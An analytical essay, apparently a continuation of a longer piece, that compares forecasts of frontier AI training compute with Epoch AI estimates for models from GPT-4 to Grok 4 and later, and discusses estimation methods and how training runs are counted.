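There is a practical case for using publication dates. In February 2023 OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4 or described its hardware, so Metaculus could not have resolved the question by training date without waiting for information that might never appear. But the question therefore measured the largest publicly known training run, which makes the 81% overestimate misleading as a guide to how much compute developers were actually using.

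Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the result low-precision. Its table lists 25,000 chips. If these were A100s running at a third of their peak speed, they would have needed about 94 days to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same speed, they would have reached the median forecast in about 22 days. GPT-4's actual compute could have been as low as the median forecast, but only if Epoch AI's estimate is more than four times too high.

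The Metaculus user Tamay (2022) asked directly about GPT-4 in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. The question opened on 19 January 2022 and drew 43 forecasters. The community prediction was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 150,000 petaFLOP/s-days, and Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2023. The prediction was about 38% too low, but the February 2023 median was much further from the GPT-4 figure.

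These forecasters had an easier task, though. They knew which developer and model the question was about. The question was also due to stay open until the end of 2023, so they could probably revise their forecasts after GPT-4's release, when outsiders had begun to estimate its compute. The resolution equals Epoch AI's estimate, so it is not an independent check on that number.

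## The record since GPT-4 and the question still open

The published record grew roughly 45-fold, from GPT-4's 243,000 petaFLOP/s-days in March 2023 to about 11 million in 2026. The systems below probably held the record during that period.

| System | Developer | Published | FLOP | petaFLOP/s-days | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 243,000 | 90% interval 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 |
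| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 579,000 | "Speculative" (a factor of 31) |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 million | "Confident" (a factor of 3) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | "Significant uncertainty" |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | almost 10^27 | 10.4 to 11.6 million | None given |

The first three rows come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch AI's database. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may never have held the record, because its estimate is based on benchmark scores and guesses about hardware, and the interval for GPT-4 extends almost as high as that estimate. The record of Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is much less doubtful, because its estimate is nine times Gemini's and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model above 10^26 FLOP.

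From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record grew 24-fold in 28 months, doubling about every six months. The median forecast for February 2023 had implied a doubling every 8.2 months. At that rate, the record would have grown from GPT-3's level to about 650,000 petaFLOP/s-days by July 2025, a ninth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article republished in Italy. It puts the total at almost 10^27 operations and more than fifty million times that of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. That multiple implies at least 9 × 10^26 operations. Bhatia's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 match Epoch AI's, so they may share a source. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4 differ by a factor of only about two, so it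 is uncertain which run was larger.

If the figure is right, growth has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six). At that rate, the record would have risen from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to about 3.7 × 10^27 by October 2026, when the article appeared.

A hardware shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that xAI used for Grok-3. At a third of peak speed, that many H100s would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, about twenty times the estimated cost of training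 Grok 4. Developers may be using most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, or they may have trained larger models they haven't published.

### The newest models

Anthropic has come closest to giving a number. In December 2026 its chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts.

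*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Anthropic release as saying that most of the models were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many with "considerably less". According to the post, a clarification on Twitter added that the limit covers the later stages of training. That limit is about 1.2 million petaFLOP/s-days, roughly a tenth of the record.

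Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, notes that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so it may not apply to larger ones such as Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. The second figure would be a new record, but both are one outsider's guesses.

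Much less evidence is available about Google's training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP, but gave no figure for eight of them, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The highest numerical estimate for a Google model on that list was still the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

xAI has a successor to Grok 4 in progress. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX, xAI's owner, described Grok 5 as "currently being trained" at its Colossus II data centre. The quoted passage doesn't mention the size of the run.

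*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch AI's data have no estimate of training compute. No developer has reported a figure for any of the leading models, and almost all leading models of the past year lack even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie points out that the companies must already know these totals, because regulators require them. Publishing them would help show how much of AI's progress comes from more computation and how much from better methods.

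### Estimating a run without its details

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, so the counting formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported total. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish these two numbers for their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware, the cost or the model's abilities.

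Grok 4 shows how this works, and how much of the result depends on assumptions. Epoch AI took what it knew of Grok-3's training, assumed how far xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours (one chip running for one hour counts as one). An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If every chip had run at its peak throughout, the total would be

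246 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

At the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, that comes to 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.0 to 5.1 million petaFLOP/s-days. Epoch AI's published figure of 5 × 10^26 would require 57% utilisation, possibly because xAI did some of the work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. If xAI used 8-bit numbers throughout, the required utilisation would be about 29%.

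The cost estimate uses the same chip-hours. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, Epoch AI gets a median of $490 million, and a second calculation from the price of the chips and electricity gives the same amount. That agreement supports the price per hour but can't confirm the number of hours, which is based on xAI's public statements. Epoch AI warns that these statements are often vague.

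Grok-3's figure has a similar weakness, despite its "confident" label. *Compute-intensive models* bases the estimate on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. If Grok-2 had taken only as much compute as GPT-4, Grok-3 would have taken about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third below the listed value. The training time on the cluster is better evidence, because the estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

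For models with no usable hardware details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI held back models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was about a third too low for Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2.

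The method also becomes less accurate over time. Better training techniques let newer models score higher with the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute their training used. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so raise their scores with computation done after training. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

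### What counts as one training run

The 2019 workshop defined an experiment as the training of one particular system. This definition was fairly clear for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in essentially one long stage. Developers now follow pretraining with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Loss measured at the end of pretraining does not include the effects of this stage.

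Reinforcement learning also raises again the question of whether to count compute used to generate training data, as with AlphaGo Zero's self-play. A language model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, each token used for training requires about 6 FLOP per parameter for training and another 20 for generating all ten attempts. The total is about 26 FLOP per parameter if generation counts and 6 if it doesn't.

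Epoch AI's data can mix totals that include the compute used for the writing with totals that leave it out. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, explains that a total may be calculated from chip-hours, which include the writing if the same chips did it, or from the steps that adjust the parameters, which don't.

Reusing a base model also makes training compute harder to count. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a base model and then releases three versions, each trained further from the last with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The third version has a cumulative total of 4.5 × 10^26, although no single stage took more than 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a system's total but records fine-tuning separately, whereas Our World in Data describes the same total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. When Epoch AI counts models above a threshold,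 it treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it is built on, as one.

The same problem may affect the July 2025 record. Epoch AI's totals for Grok-3 and Grok 4 differ by only about 8%. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's base model, most of the operations counted toward the July record were also counted toward the February one.

Models can also learn from the output of larger models, a technique called distillation. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the base model behind Mythos 5. The smaller model's compute total would usually exclude the larger model's compute, though the smaller model could not have been made the same way without it.

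Number format also matters more than it did in 2021. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on older chips. Epoch AI counts operations regardless of precision, as OpenAI did, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips could more than quadruple its recorded compute.

### The tournament's last date

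The tournament's compute question has four dates. Metaculus resolved the first two and shows a dash instead of a result for the third. An essay from a 2022 forecasting contest mentions forecasts for 2026 and 2031, so the third date probably fell in 2026. If it fell in January or February, like the first two, the answer based on Epoch AI's figures would be 5.8 million, for Grok 4.

Metaculus closed the question to new forecasts on 14 March 2025 and has scheduled the final resolution for 31 December 2030, which fits the essay's "2031" if the last date is at the turn of the year. In October 2024 the forecast for that date looked like this:

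| | petaFLOP/s-days | FLOP | Yearly growth needed from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 7.02 million | 6.1 × 10^26 | none: already passed |
| Median | 71.9 million | 6.2 × 10^27 | 1.6-fold |
| Upper quartile | 1.1 billion | 9.5 × 10^28 | 3.1-fold |

The last column starts from GPT-6 Astra at 10^27 FLOP, or 11.6 million petaFLOP/s-days. To reach the median, the record has to grow 6.2-fold in just under 4.1 years:

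6.2^(1 ÷ 4.07) ≈ 1.57 per year

That is a doubling about every 18 months. If the starting point is Grok 4 instead, the required growth is 1.9-fold a year. Both rates are far below the fivefold a year that Epoch AI measures. At that rate, the record would pass the median in early 2028 and reach about 8 billion petaFLOP/s-days by the end of 2030.

The forecast was cautious when people made it. Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record in October 2024, and the record had to grow only about 2.2-fold a year from there to reach the median. Grok-3 then raised the record ninefold within four months. The October quartiles don't reflect Grok-3, which came out less than a month before forecasting closed. The forecasters were also very unsure, with an upper quartile 157 times the lower one, compared with 4.3 times for February 2023.

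Physical limits would allow training runs much larger than the median forecast. In a study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI found that data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing, would support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Even the lower end is 60% above the median forecast. The largest known data centre already has about 1.1 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's calculation assumes the more efficient chips expected in 2030.

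An outcome below the median would therefore probably mean that developers had chosen to use their compute elsewhere, that investment had fallen, or that governments had restricted large runs. It could also mean that nobody outside the companies knew the size of the largest run. Metaculus could resolve the earlier dates from estimates based on published details, but many of the newest models have no such estimates.

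### Other forecasts of large training runs

Newer forecasting questions often name Epoch AI as a source for resolving them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a model published by 31 May 2027 will have used at least 10^27 FLOP, with separate forecasts for American and other developers. The organisers use the developer's statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, regardless of its confidence label. If a model is published without compute information, they wait for an estimate and then resolve the question as of the model's publication date.

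These rules avoid some of the ambiguity of the 2021 question, but they make the result sensitive to small differences between estimates. GPT-6 Astra, at "almost" 10^27, would fall just short. An estimate 10% higher could change the answer from No to Yes, and the margin of error on even Epoch AI's most confident figures is well above 10%. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, a model would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025.

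In February 2024 Metaculus opened a question with a lower threshold, 10^26 FLOP (Metaculus, 2024). The community forecast reached 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok-3, which was well above the threshold. The forecasters were broadly right about the size of coming models, but the annulled question does not count toward their scores.

In a related forecast in May 2025, Epoch AI projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Nobody can check this properly while so many leading models lack compute estimates, but Anthropic's statement suggests that the median was too high, since most of the company's 2026 models would not count.

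Forecasts of training cost differ from forecasts of compute because the price of an operation falls as chips improve. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median for the first year was $127.7 million, with quartiles of $60 million and $214 million. The question resolved at $178 million, so the median was 28% too low and the outcome fell at about the 66th percentile. For the following years the medians were $379 million and $873 million, and the last was at or near the top of the range, $1 billion.
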